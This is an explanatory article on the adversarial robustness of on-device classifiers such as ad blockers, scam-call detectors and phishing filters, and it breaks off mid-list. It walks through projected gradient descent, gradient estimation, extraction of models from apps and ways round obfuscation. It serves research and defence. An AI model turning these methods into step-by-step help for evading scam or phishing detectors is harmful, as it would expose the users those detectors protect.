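# Adversarial robustness of on-device classifiers under real-time constraints

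## Classifiers on the user's device and adversarial examples

An on-device classifier is a machine-learning model that runs on a person's own phone or computer and sorts inputs into categories without sending them to a server. Phones use such models to blur nude pictures and warn about fraudulent calls, and browsers use them to spot scam pages. Often someone benefits when the model is wrong, such as a fraudster whose call passes as ordinary or an advertiser whose ad stays on the page. Adversarial robustness is how reliably a classifier returns the right label when someone has altered the input to cause an error.

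Running a classifier on the user's device in real time favours the attacker. Anyone can install the software and study its model for as long as they like, while the classifier has to label each input within a fraction of a second on ordinary hardware. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) studied ad blockers in *AdVersarial* and concluded that they work in "essentially the worst threat model for visual classifiers". How far that conclusion applies to other on-device classifiers depends on how much the attacker's knowledge of the model and the classifier's time limit each contribute to the threat.

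### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier with two classes, such as "spam" and "not spam", computes a single score from its input, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the input looks more like the class the software is searching for. The software labels anything that scores above a fixed threshold as "spam". Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

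A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Raising the threshold for flagging can only remove flags, so false positives fall or stay level while false negatives rise or stay level. Lowering it does the reverse. The developer needs a better model to reduce both at once.

The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is and how rare the harmful class is. Suppose that 0.01 per cent of emails are spam, and that a filter catches 99 per cent of spam and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. Out of a million emails, it catches 99 of the 100 spam messages and misfiles 9,999 legitimate ones. A developer whose software checks every page or call therefore has good reason to set a high threshold, but this means an attacker doesn't have to lower a score as much to evade detection.

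An attacker can try to make the classifier miss what it should catch (evasion) or flag something harmless (a false trigger). In an ad blocker, evasion lets an ad appear on the screen, and a false trigger removes content that isn't an ad.

### Classifiers in use in 2025 and 2026

Apple's Communication Safety feature, on by default for children under 18, checks photos and videos that a child receives or is about to send. It blurs those it flags for nudity or, from iOS 27, for gore and violence. Adults can switch on a similar check called Sensitive Content Warning. 404 Media's *Apple’s iMessage Scanning Flagged a Video of My Friend's Dog as Nudity* describes an everyday false positive of the adult version. The dog lay on its back with its nipples in view, and the recipient had to tap to see the video.

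Google's Scam Detection monitors phone calls in real time and warns the user when the caller's speech fits patterns common in fraud. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, the company is extending the feature from its Pixel phones to Samsung's Galaxy S26 series in the United States, and a version for text messages is available in more than 20 countries. The call version is off by default and never runs on calls with the user's contacts. Google's *Use Scam Detection* says that the call version uses Gemini Nano, a small language model built for phones, on the Pixel 9 and later, and warns that the feature "is not 100% accurate".

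The scareware blocker in Microsoft's Edge browser targets web pages that fill the screen with a fake virus alert and a phone number to call. Edge runs a local model on full-screen pages. When the model flags one, the browser leaves full-screen mode, stops the sound and lets the user close the page or continue. The blocker is on by default on computers with more than 2 GB of memory and at least five processor cores, and it does not run on those with less than 1 GB or fewer than two cores. Google's Chrome has its own classifier for phishing pages.

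LG Uplus, a South Korean mobile operator, has put two detectors into its calling app, ixi-O. One checks a running transcript of the call for signs of voice phishing ("vishing"), and the other detects synthetic voices. The company launched the synthetic-voice detector on 30 June 2025 after training it on 3,000 hours of call data, according to Asia Business Daily's *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds... LG Uplus Commercializes 'Anti-DeepVoice'*. In December 2025 the operator conceded that some ixi-O functions run on servers, though Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus* lists both detectors among those that run on the phone.

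*Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025), a case study from the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, reports an accuracy of 95 per cent and about 5,500 detections a month. Accuracy is a weak measure for scam-call detection because it combines missed scams and false alarms in one figure. If fewer than one in twenty everyday calls is a scam, a detector that never gave a warning would be more than 95 per cent accurate.

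### Why the model sits on the device, and how it fits

Makers give privacy as their first reason for running classifiers on the user's device. Apple states that it neither sees the pictures nor learns that its software flagged one, and Google says that call audio never leaves the phone. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) add two more reasons in *SoK*, a survey of AI on mobile devices. A local model avoids the delay of a round trip to a server, and it works without a network. Delay matters a good deal in fraud detection, because an analysis that finishes after the call is too late for a victim who has already sent the money.

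A classifier that runs on the user's device has to be small. Developers normally train it on large machines and then compress it. Quantisation stores each weight (a number the model learned in training) at lower precision. For example, a developer might replace a 32-bit weight w with an 8-bit integer q and a scale s that many weights share, so that w ≈ s·q. This shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size, and integer arithmetic is faster on most phone chips. Pruning deletes weights or whole units that contribute little to the output. The developer then saves the model's structure and weights together in a standard file format, such as LiteRT's .tflite or Core ML's .mlmodel, and the app's maker delivers that file to every user, including attackers.

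*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) reviews 71 works from 2019 to 2025. Roughly a third of the attack papers it covers concern adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers do. Many defences against adversarial examples exist outside on-device research, but few were designed for a phone's processor.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. *Adversarial Robustness*, a conference tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, shows a photograph that a network labels "pig" with 91 per cent confidence. After they add a faint pattern, multiplied by 0.005, the network labels the result "airliner" with 99 per cent confidence. The pattern looks like noise to a person, but an algorithm computed it to mislead the network.

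To say how slight a change is, researchers treat an image as a list of numbers x, one for each colour value of each pixel, normally scaled to run from 0 to 1. The change is a second list δ of the same length, and the altered image is x + δ. Two measures of the size of δ are common:

- the l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images
- the l∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, the biggest change to any single value.

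Two changes to an image can have almost the same l2 norm but very different l∞ norms. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, which has 3,072 colour values, shifting every value by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 1.74 and an l∞ norm of 0.03. Turning one black pixel white gives an l2 norm of 1.73 and an l∞ norm of 1.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker is assumed to make under a stated norm. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used fixed budgets of 8/255 for l∞ and 1.0 for l2. Such budgets are an imperfect proxy for "too small for a person to notice". Mądry and Kolter point to work in which rotating and shifting a picture was enough to fool leading vision models, and a rotation can be a huge change when measured pixel by pixel. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited". They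 still defend it because a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, although one that resists them may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find an adversarial example is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss function L, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the right answer, and the gradient of L, which gives for each input value the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss. With images and an l∞ budget, the algorithm goes like this:

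1. Choose a random starting change δ with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Run the model on x + δ and compute the gradient of L with respect to the input.
3. Move every entry of δ by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss: δ ← δ + α·sign(∇L).
4. Clip every entry of δ back into the range from −ε to ε, and every value of x + δ back into the range from 0 to 1. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

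Step 4 is the projection. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, remarks that the usual name, projected gradient descent, is wrong because the procedure climbs the loss. To evade a scam detector, the attacker can define L so that it grows as the scam score falls, and may stop once the score is below the threshold. To cause a false trigger, the attacker reverses the sign of L.

Tiny changes are enough because their effects add up. Near x, the loss changes by roughly g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, where g is the gradient. Under an l∞ budget, the attacker maximizes this sum by setting each δᵢ to ε with the sign of gᵢ, which gives ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Each term may be minute, but an image supplies thousands of them, and they all increase the loss. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes this one step at full size. PGD takes many short steps because the approximation holds only close to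 the current point.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better than PGD. The same paper also describes a case where PGD did badly, which is relevant to how much knowledge an attacker should be assumed to have.

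### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be scores or just labels, or sees no outputs and prepares adversarial examples on a similar model, hoping they will also fool the target. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues hold that only adaptive attacks test a defence properly, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that one should assume the enemy knows the system.

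PGD failed on a handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. Under an l2 budget, it could not find adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5, a change large enough to alter which digit a person would read. The network had learned to cut pixel values off at a threshold in its first layer, which probably made its gradients less useful to PGD. An attack that used only the network's decisions, and no gradients, showed that the network was much less robust than the PGD results suggested. Researchers call this effect gradient masking. The network is still vulnerable, but the usual gradient-based attacks no longer reveal its weaknesses, so an attacker who understands the defence uses a different method.

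### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may make any change within the budget. Ordinary testing cannot measure it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately.

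Researchers cannot test every permitted change to an input, so they run an attack and count the inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. *RobustBench* (2020) explains that this count is only an upper bound on the number of inputs that withstand every permitted change, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change alters the classifier's label for a given input. Counting the correctly labeled inputs that have certificates gives a lower bound, which is often very low.

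One network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist PGD shows how much the attack matters. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an l∞ budget of 8/255 in every test.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, prepared on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, prepared on a copy with the same training | 64.2% |
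| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

The network's robust accuracy is at most 45.8 per cent, but someone who ran only the weakest of these attacks could report that it loses barely a percentage point of accuracy.

The perturbation budget, ε, matters as much. In *DRIFT* (2025), a defended image classifier scores 76.13 per cent against PGD at 2/255 and 58.62 per cent at 20/255. The attack took no account of the defence, and the paper treats the numbers as an upper bound. Testing with very large budgets helps reveal whether an attack is too weak. Once ε exceeds 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70 per cent at ε = 0.7 as evidence that its evaluation, which used only FGSM, was unreliable.

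Even a sound comparison of defences at one perturbation budget ε may not hold at another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plotted robust accuracy against ε for published defences and found that the curves of different models can cross. When they moved ε away from the usual benchmark value under the l2 norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

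## The threat model: what the attacker controls and wants

Any figure for robust accuracy assumes a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's budget, knowledge of the classifier and aim. Tramèr and colleagues based theirs on online advertising, in which publishers run websites, ad networks fill the ad spaces on them and advertisers supply the ads. All three lose money when an ad blocker works, so they all have a reason to evade it.

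Publishers can also use false triggers to detect ad blockers. A publisher can add a harmless decoy that an ad blocker is likely to mistake for an ad, then run a script to check whether the decoy has disappeared. If it has, the site can refuse to show the page until the visitor turns the ad blocker off. According to Tramèr and colleagues, about 30 per cent of the 10,000 most popular websites used such decoys. People with no stake in advertising may attack too, because anyone who posts on a social network can show content to other users, whose ad blockers will examine it.

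### The argument in five premises

The case for calling this essentially the worst threat model for a visual classifier has five premises:

1. The attacker has the model, which comes with the ad blocker.
2. The attacker prepares offline and can test an attack before releasing it. The defender sees nothing of the failed attempts.
3. The defender must answer every input on consumer hardware and within a latency budget, the time in which an answer is still of use. This rules out very large models and human review.
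4. Evasion and false triggers both do harm, so refusing to answer is no way out.
5. The attacker can get the prepared input in front of the classifier. A publisher's page reaches the visitor's browser as digital data, with no camera or bad lighting in between.

Offline preparation helps the attacker partly because it lets the attacker move after the defender. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to commit to a method first, because the defender can then collect samples of the attack and train a new model on them. With on-device software, the developer normally releases a model first and the attacker then designs an attack for it. The developer can retrain on the attacks that turn up, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that this takes far more resources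 than generating a new attack and is unlikely to protect against different perturbations. Each update also gives the attacker the new model.

Some proposed defences try to detect that an input has been tampered with, without working out its true label. Even perfect detection would not protect an ad blocker, because it must still either show or hide the suspicious element, which might be an ad disguised as ordinary content or a decoy disguised as an ad. If it hides the element, the decoy succeeds, and if it shows the element, the ad gets through.

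The attacker in this threat model has some limits. A publisher doesn't know in advance whether a visitor uses an ad blocker. Tramèr and colleagues also assume that publishers and ad networks follow advertising rules and don't want to spoil the page for readers, so the ad has to stay presentable and its "Sponsored" label legible.

### Six cases

The premises hold to different degrees for other attackers. One contrasting case is the designer of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle (often distorted text) that a website uses to tell people from programs. The designer acts as the attacker because they want a program to misread an image.

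| Attacker and target | Has the model | Can prepare and test offline | Defender must answer at once | Refusing to answer is no help | Controls the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher against an ad blocker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Phisher against a browser's phishing detector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Phone owner against a scanner on that phone | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Partly | Yes |
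| Stranger trying to get someone else's post hidden | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Caller against a live voice-clone detector | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| CAPTCHA designer against a solving program | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |

A publisher writes the page but cannot edit the ads, which arrive from the ad network in separate frames. The ad network controls only those frames. Each therefore needs an attack that works whatever the other supplies. This makes the attack harder, but the experiments on ad blockers show that it is still possible.

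A phisher builds the whole page but may have to defeat several models with one attack. In Chrome, a phishing page has to get past two classifiers (Miao, 2023). A browser that detects tampering can show a warning, an option the ad blocker lacks, because a phisher wants only to evade detection and an honest bank has little reason to disguise its login page. A detector of adversarial examples would therefore be more useful in a browser than in an ad blocker, provided it seldom mistook an ordinary page for a manipulated one.

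Suppose a phone checks its owner's pictures for prohibited images. The owner chooses the pictures, can edit them freely and can test them against the scanner. The scanner has little time if it checks each picture just before the owner sends it, but it could scan stored photographs overnight while the phone charges. The owner gains only from evasion, so the scanner could treat a doubtful picture as a match. This would become risky if other people could send the owner pictures made to trigger the scanner.

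Tramèr and colleagues attacked their own model, which finds ads in a screenshot of a whole web page. They showed that one Facebook user can upload an altered image that makes the ad blocker hide another user's harmless post, without changing that post. The attack works because the model processes the whole screenshot at once, so pixels in one place can affect where it finds ads in another. A classifier that examined each post separately would not have this weakness.

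A caller with a cloned voice can install the detector and study it at home, but cannot record the whole call in advance because the victim talks back. So the caller needs a change to the audio that works on any sentence and survives the phone network's compression. Audio classifiers are open to attack in easier conditions. Tramèr and colleagues attacked AdblockRadio, a program that classifies four-second stretches of a radio stream as speech, music or advertising. They used projected gradient descent to add almost inaudible noise to an ad, and the program no longer detected the ad. Unlike a caller, a radio station has the finished recording beforehand and sends it as a digital stream.

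An attacker needs more than control of the input to put a classifier in the worst position. CAPTCHA designers control every pixel, yet programs can solve CAPTCHAs. Tramèr and colleagues explain that, without the solver's model, the designer has to find distortions that defeat every model and still leave the text readable to people. The solver also has more time than an ad blocker and doesn't need to worry about false positives. Knowledge of the model makes a large difference. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites tests in realistic settings where attackers with incomplete knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for attackers with full knowledge.

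### Whether the attacker can reach the classifier

Huang and colleagues raise the most serious objection to applying the argument widely. They distinguish attackers who control a model's input from those who have the model file and those who watch the model run. They accept that having the file is realistic, but call control of the input "a strong and less practical assumption", because the user normally decides what a phone app processes.

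Huang and colleagues give the example of an app that checks a photograph of the user's skin for signs of melanoma. An attacker could extract the model and compute a perturbation that makes the model miss every melanoma. But the user takes the photograph on their own phone, so the attacker has no way to add the perturbation to it. The attacker could instead alter the app to distort pictures before they reach the model, but would have to get the altered version onto the user's phone. The researchers conclude that "local model exposure does not directly translate into system-level exploitability".

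This argument holds for the skin app, and it is a good reason not to treat every extracted model as a working attack, but it does not apply to web content. A user chooses which page to open, but not which pixels it contains. Similarly, a user decides whether to look at a message or answer a call, but someone else supplies the content. Software that screens incoming material exists because strangers supply that material, so an attacker has access to the input by default.

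Most products now in use are of this type. Scammers build the pages that Edge's scareware blocker examines and speak on the calls that Google's Scam Detection monitors, and other people supply the pictures that a child receives. When Apple's Communication Safety checks a picture that the child is about to send, the user does control the input, as Huang and colleagues say. But a child who wants to get a picture past the filter is also the attacker, and controlling the input makes the attack easier.

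An attacker has partial control over what cameras and microphones pick up. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant in the same room. The device's owner didn't choose that input, but the attacker doesn't fully control it because the sound has to cross a noisy room. The attack fails if the assistant reads the command back aloud and someone is there to hear it.

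Whether an on-device classifier meets the fifth premise therefore depends on who creates its inputs and who gains from its errors. An app that labels the user's own photographs for the user's benefit is fairly safe from adversarial examples, even if its model is easy to copy. A filter for other people's content is at risk because those people may gain by evading it.

### Whether the changes have to be small

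Most research on adversarial examples gives the attacker a random input and allows only a small change to it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to work under such a rule, with changes that nobody could tell from the original, and did not find a compelling one. Real attackers usually have more freedom:

- Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to preserve the content, but can crop the picture or film a television screen. The viewers want to see the match and will put up with it.
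- A spammer has to deliver a message, but can design the image that carries it from scratch.
- A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by its face recognition can show the camera anything at all.

An attacker can sometimes succeed without an adversarial example. In a common research scenario, someone alters a stop sign slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues observe that knocking the sign over is easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

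Tramèr and colleagues reply that ad blocking is "a perfect example" of the standard research setting. An ad network has to get a particular ad onto a particular page and cannot keep trying different ads until one gets past the blocker. It also wants the reader not to notice anything odd.

The reply is partly convincing. Unlike the spammer, the ad network does start from a fixed ad. But the reader never sees the original next to the altered version. The ad only has to look good and keep its message, and an advertiser might accept a different background or a new border. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, such a change preserves the content but isn't indistinguishable from the original. The phisher can change even more, because the page only needs to convince a victim who may be in a hurry.

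The objection doesn't improve the defender's position, because the five premises allow the attacker to make large changes as well as small ones. It does weaken the evidence for defences, because a phisher has no reason to stay within the perturbation budget that the developer tested.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Other sceptics accept that gradient-based attacks work but doubt that criminals use them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and found two results for the keyword "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector combines several image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about half of these and picked out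 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the 100 relied on old tricks such as blurring or cropping a logo.

Their explanation is that attackers pick the cheapest method that works, and blurring a logo costs almost nothing. They quote the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who says the main expense is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark, rather than computing the perturbation.

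The phishing data are weaker evidence than they look. Attackers could not inspect the company's detector or see its scores. They could only subscribe to the company's product and wait to see whether a page landed on its blocklist, so they could not compute gradients unless they built a similar model of their own. The sample is also selective, because it contains only pages that left the detector unsure. A successful gradient-based attack might have given a page such a harmless score that no analyst looked at it. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot be certain, and that the only sure way to find out would be to ask the attackers.

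Later evidence is mixed. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024), a study of more than 451,000 real phishing sites, found simple tricks such as recoloured logos, but also pages that imitate harmless logos in the numerical features that detectors compare. Those pages are closer to adversarial examples, though they don't establish that anyone used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the sceptical case for network intrusion detection systems, arguing that a real attacker cannot obtain the deployed model's gradients, that outsiders cannot readily query the system, and that network data leave little room for arbitrary changes.

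The first two reasons do not apply to a model on the user's device. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's server-side defences against spam. An early layer blocks automated activity, including rapid repeated queries, and later layers examine the account and its behaviour before any model classifies the content. A spammer whose post disappears typically cannot tell which layer caught it. But a phisher can test pages against a browser's classifier on their own device as many times as they like and see the result each time.

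Raff and colleagues, who are also sceptics, rate evasion with full knowledge of the model as "Impractical" against the average company, because an attacker who has broken in far enough to get the model can usually do worse things. But they make an exception for software that goes to end users and that a motivated attacker can reverse-engineer, and they recommend robust models there. Their example is the antivirus program Cylance. Researchers worked out from the product which files it trusted, then added strings from those files to malware, which Cylance then accepted as harmless. The attack required having the software but no gradients.

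Gradient-based attacks can also be the easier option once a model is public. Gmail uses a small model, Magika, to identify an attachment's file type and send it to the appropriate malware scanner. Google had published the same model, including its weights. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) concede in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that there are very few known cases of criminals using gradient-based attacks, and that such attacks are rarely the easiest option. But here, misleading Magika was easier than fooling the specialised scanner behind it. With Gmail's permission, they showed that changing 13 bytes of a file misled Magika in 90 per cent of cases.

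Google has since deployed a defence, and a well-resourced attacker now needs to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues assumed in their tests of the defence that the attacker doesn't know everything about the deployed model. Google can keep those details secret because Gmail's model runs on its own servers, whereas an app's developer has to put them on the attacker's phone.

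The dispute over gradients therefore matters less to the five-premise argument than it first seems. An attacker with a copy of the model can try blurred logos one after another until one passes, and use gradients only if simpler methods fail. The small number of recorded gradient-based attacks is good evidence about what attackers have needed so far, but mostly against systems they couldn't inspect, so we can infer little from it about what they could do to a model they hold.

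The share of inputs that are attacks affects how much accuracy a developer should give up for robustness. Raff and colleagues offer a simple model of the choice. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary classifier and p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and assume that every attack on it succeeds. Its error rate is (1 − p)(1 − A) + p. A robust classifier has accuracy A − z on all inputs, attacks included, so its error rate is 1 − A + z. The two error rates are equal when z = A·p. If the ordinary classifier is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, the robust classifier makes fewer errors only if z is less than 0.95 percentage points. The calculation weights all errors equally and leaves out the cost of training.

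Few robust models lose so little accuracy, which is why Raff and colleagues advise most companies against them. But for on-device software, p, the share of inputs that are attacked, can change quickly. Every copy of the program contains the same model, so an attack that works on one works on all, and other attackers can reuse it without understanding it. If a reusable attack spread to 20 per cent of inputs, the same formula would justify giving up as much as 19 percentage points of accuracy.

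## How attackers get the model, and whether it can be hidden

The argument's first premise is that the attacker has the model. Every user of an on-device classifier receives a copy, but the developer can encrypt the file, disguise its contents or keep part of it in protected hardware. These measures would defeat the premise if they kept the model secret and an attacker could do little without it.

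### How many models are exposed

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Of the 1,468 apps found to contain machine-learning models, 602 (41 per cent) did not encrypt them, so anyone could copy the models out of the app package. The unencrypted share was 74 per cent on Google Play, but only about a third in the Chinese store that supplied most of the sample.

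The researchers then tried to recover encrypted models from 82 apps. They got the machine-learning feature to run in 29 and recovered the model from 18 of those, or 62 per cent (the paper gives 66). In most of the other apps they never reached the feature, often because the app required a local bank account or phone number, so the result is weak evidence of how well those apps protect their models. The team deliberately used simple methods and regards its findings as a lower bound.

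Encryption failed in these cases because a phone has to decrypt a model before running it. This leaves an unencrypted copy in the memory of a device that the attacker controls. Many app developers also buy their models from the same suppliers. The models that Sun and colleagues recovered appeared in 347 apps in total, and 81 apps shared a single model that checks whether a live person is in front of the camera.

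In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) started from 427,471 free apps available on Google Play in September 2021 and confirmed that 1,511 ran machine learning on the phone. Their tool ran the models in 1,250 of these apps (82.73 per cent) on inputs the researchers chose. The percentage is of apps, not of the 15,435 models. The tool runs the app's own code, which lets an attacker query the model without limit but does not reveal its weights.

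Protection made some difference to how often the tool succeeded. It worked on 38 of the 85 apps with encrypted models, compared with 940 of the 1,025 whose models were in undocumented formats. But it worked on only 274 of the 401 apps with plain, readable models. Ren and colleagues examined 50 of the failures and attributed most of them to the limits of their software.

Other evidence suggests that extraction can be hard. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, analysed more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Taking models from the app package worked for 48.81 per cent of all models and 33.83 per cent of distinct ones. Techniques that read a phone's memory, or infer the model from side effects such as timing, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

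The first two of these surveys cover apps that are now at least five years old, many of which edit selfies or recognise faces rather than screen content from strangers. The percentages may therefore be wrong for today's scam detectors and ad blockers. The surveys do show that apps commonly shipped with unprotected models, and researchers have since extracted the phishing classifier from Chrome, a far more prominent target.

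### From a model file to gradients

An attacker who has the model file still needs gradients for white-box access, and computing these means working backwards through every operation in the model. TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), the most popular format for models on phones, supports only the forward calculation from input to answer. Some of its operations use 8-bit integers, for which the usual development frameworks cannot compute gradients. But the file contains the model's structure and weights, so the attacker has the necessary information and is missing only the software to compute gradients.

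In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) introduced REOM, a tool that translates a TFLite model into PyTorch, a framework that computes gradients, and replaces or removes incompatible operations. They tested it on 244 models from Google Play apps. Existing tools could convert only 16 of them, while REOM converted 226 (92.6 per cent). All 18 failures involved custom or obsolete operations. On nine image classifiers, the accuracy of the copy and the original differed by at most 1.36 percentage points.

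The researchers then attacked these nine classifiers in two ways, preparing adversarial examples on the converted copy or on a surrogate model, which the attacker owns and which resembles the target. To make the surrogate, they trained a similar public model further for the same task. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that projected gradient descent made the original phone model misclassify, under two l2 budgets.

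| Classifier | Copy, ε = 0.01 | Surrogate, ε = 0.01 | Copy, ε = 1.0 | Surrogate, ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 89.03 | 4.56 | 99.65 | 10.23 |
| Plants | 72.31 | 2.64 | 99.92 | 41.40 |
| Cassava disease | 57.97 | 1.31 | 99.87 | 30.86 |
| Birds | 56.00 | 1.30 | 99.49 | 27.72 |
| Insects | 41.82 | 0.62 | 96.27 | 23.89 |
| Fruit | 2.90 | 0 | 99.55 | 4.02 |
| Skin cancer | 1.91 | 0 | 100 | 3.02 |
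| Plant disease | 0.80 | 0 | 100 | 1.96 |
| Sign language | 0.60 | 0 | 100 | 12.42 |

Zhou and colleagues sum up their result as a rise in attack success from 10.23 to 89.03 per cent with perturbations a hundred times smaller. These figures apply only to the ImageNet classifier, and they compare attacks using the surrogate at the larger budget with attacks using the copy at the smaller one. Four of the nine classifiers resisted attacks at the smaller budget almost completely. At the larger budget, the copy beat the surrogate on every classifier, usually by a wide margin, which is better evidence that gradients matter. A surrogate closer to the target would have narrowed the gap.

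A developer can avoid shipping a model file by compiling the model into machine code, which is much harder to read. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, reversed this process for versions of 12 common networks. They recovered nearly identical models from 88 compiled programs that did not use quantisation. They recovered only approximations from eight quantised programs, and the top-ranked label from these was correct 72 per cent of the time on average. Quantisation therefore also makes exact recovery harder, though an approximate copy may still serve as a surrogate.

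### Encryption and obfuscation

Encryption hides the model file in storage and in transit to the phone. Some schemes also tie the model to its app. MMGuard, one of the systems that Huang and colleagues review, changes the model so that it works properly only with a key derived from the app's signature. This adds 449 milliseconds on average each time the model starts, not each time it processes an input, so it hardly affects the latency budget. However, the check runs on the attacker's own phone, where the attacker can study or alter it.

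Obfuscation leaves the model usable but makes it hard to understand. ModelObfuscator renames the model's parts, conceals its parameters and adds misleading layers and connections. According to Huang and colleagues, it slows the model by only about 1 per cent, but takes about 20 per cent more working memory and adds between 3.2 and 59.8 MB to the app. The paper on DynaMO, a later system, showed that an attacker could defeat ModelObfuscator by observing the model as it ran. DynaMO cut the share of weights that an attacker could extract from 98.76 to 52.52 per cent, but used 28.1 per cent more working memory.

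These systems add little enough delay for a real-time classifier, but an obfuscated model still has to produce the right outputs. Huang and colleagues point out that the hidden pieces must combine into the original function whenever the model runs, so an attacker has something to observe.

An attacker may not need to remove the obfuscation to make adversarial examples. If the obfuscated model gives the same score as the original for every input, the two scores have the same gradient with respect to the input. Where the software cannot compute that gradient, the attacker can estimate it from the model's outputs. Raising only input value i by a small amount h changes the loss by roughly h·gᵢ, where gᵢ is the i-th component of the loss gradient. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, estimating every gᵢ this way takes 3,073 runs of the model, one for the original image and one for each input value.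 Other methods need fewer runs, and the attacker can run the model any number of times.

Few developers seem to have had a good way to protect their models. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major companies whose apps had leaked models, and five replied. Two said they had no practical protection, and one of those two was waiting for hardware that could provide it.

### Trusted execution environments

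A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that hides code and data from the rest of the device, including the operating system. If the whole classifier runs inside one, the phone's owner cannot simply read the weights from memory. But a TEE usually has little memory and no easy access to the graphics processor (GPU) or other chips that make models fast. Sun and colleagues found that 54 per cent of machine-learning apps used the GPU, and concluded that running a model entirely inside a TEE was not viable for such apps.

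More recent systems have reduced the overhead. Huang and colleagues' TZ-LLM runs a whole language model inside a phone's TEE and gives it access to the phone's AI chip. The first piece of output takes 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer to arrive, and the rest takes 1.3 to 4.9 per cent longer. Memory should be less of an obstacle for a small classifier than for a language model, since the models that Sun and colleagues recovered took up 20 MB at most.

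Delays of this size could fit many latency budgets. But each system depends on particular chips and software, and Huang and colleagues find that phones still lack a widely adopted way for developers to run models in a TEE. An operating system's maker is better placed to run a model in one than an ad blocker's developer is.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes the usual compromise for large models. The TEE keeps the secrets and the light work, and the GPU, which the attacker can observe, does the heavy arithmetic on disguised weights. Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplying an input by a table of weights. Suppose the table consists of n weight vectors with n numbers each. One simple scheme works like this:

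1. The TEE multiplies each weight vector by a secret number and shuffles the order of the vectors.
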